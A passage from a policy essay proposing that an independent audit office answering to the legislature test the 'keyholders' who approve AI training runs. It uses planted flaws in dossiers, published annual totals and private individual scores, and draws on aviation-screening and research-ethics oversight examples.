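The secretariat can't run these tests, because they partly test the secretariat, and neither can the developers. The ministry responsible for AI would be a poor choice if it wanted particular training runs to go ahead. Arrangements for similar tests elsewhere vary. England's Health Research Authority treats its shared exercises as an internal audit and sends the results to the committees that took part. In Britain's airports, the contractor QinetiQ manages the set of threat items used for the test images and reviews the images for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, according to its own page, *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

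If the body that supervises the keyholders from day to day also has to test them, it might neglect that work. The US Government Accountability Office found that US health agencies oversee about 2,300 research review boards but inspect few of them. One agency aims for only three or four routine inspections a year.

An audit office that answers to the legislature, as GAO does, would be best suited to run the tests for keyholders. It has no stake in any run, and it already investigates ministries against their wishes. It would need technical help, which it could get from specialists who don't advise the panel. Developers, their critics and former keyholders could each propose kinds of flaws, and the office could choose among the proposals by lot, so that no one group decided which flaws the panel learned to look for. The office should also write down how it will score each test before giving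 the test to the keyholders.

The office should publish totals every year, including missed flaws, wrong refusals, confidence intervals and specialists' results on the same dossiers. Individual scores should go only to the person concerned, or the tests would become a way to shame unpopular keyholders. The flaws could stay secret for a year or two, because a developer who learned that the panel never checked annexes could hide bad news there. The office should publish a poor total at once, even though it might encourage weak applications, because legislators who didn't know about it would have no reason to fix the briefings.
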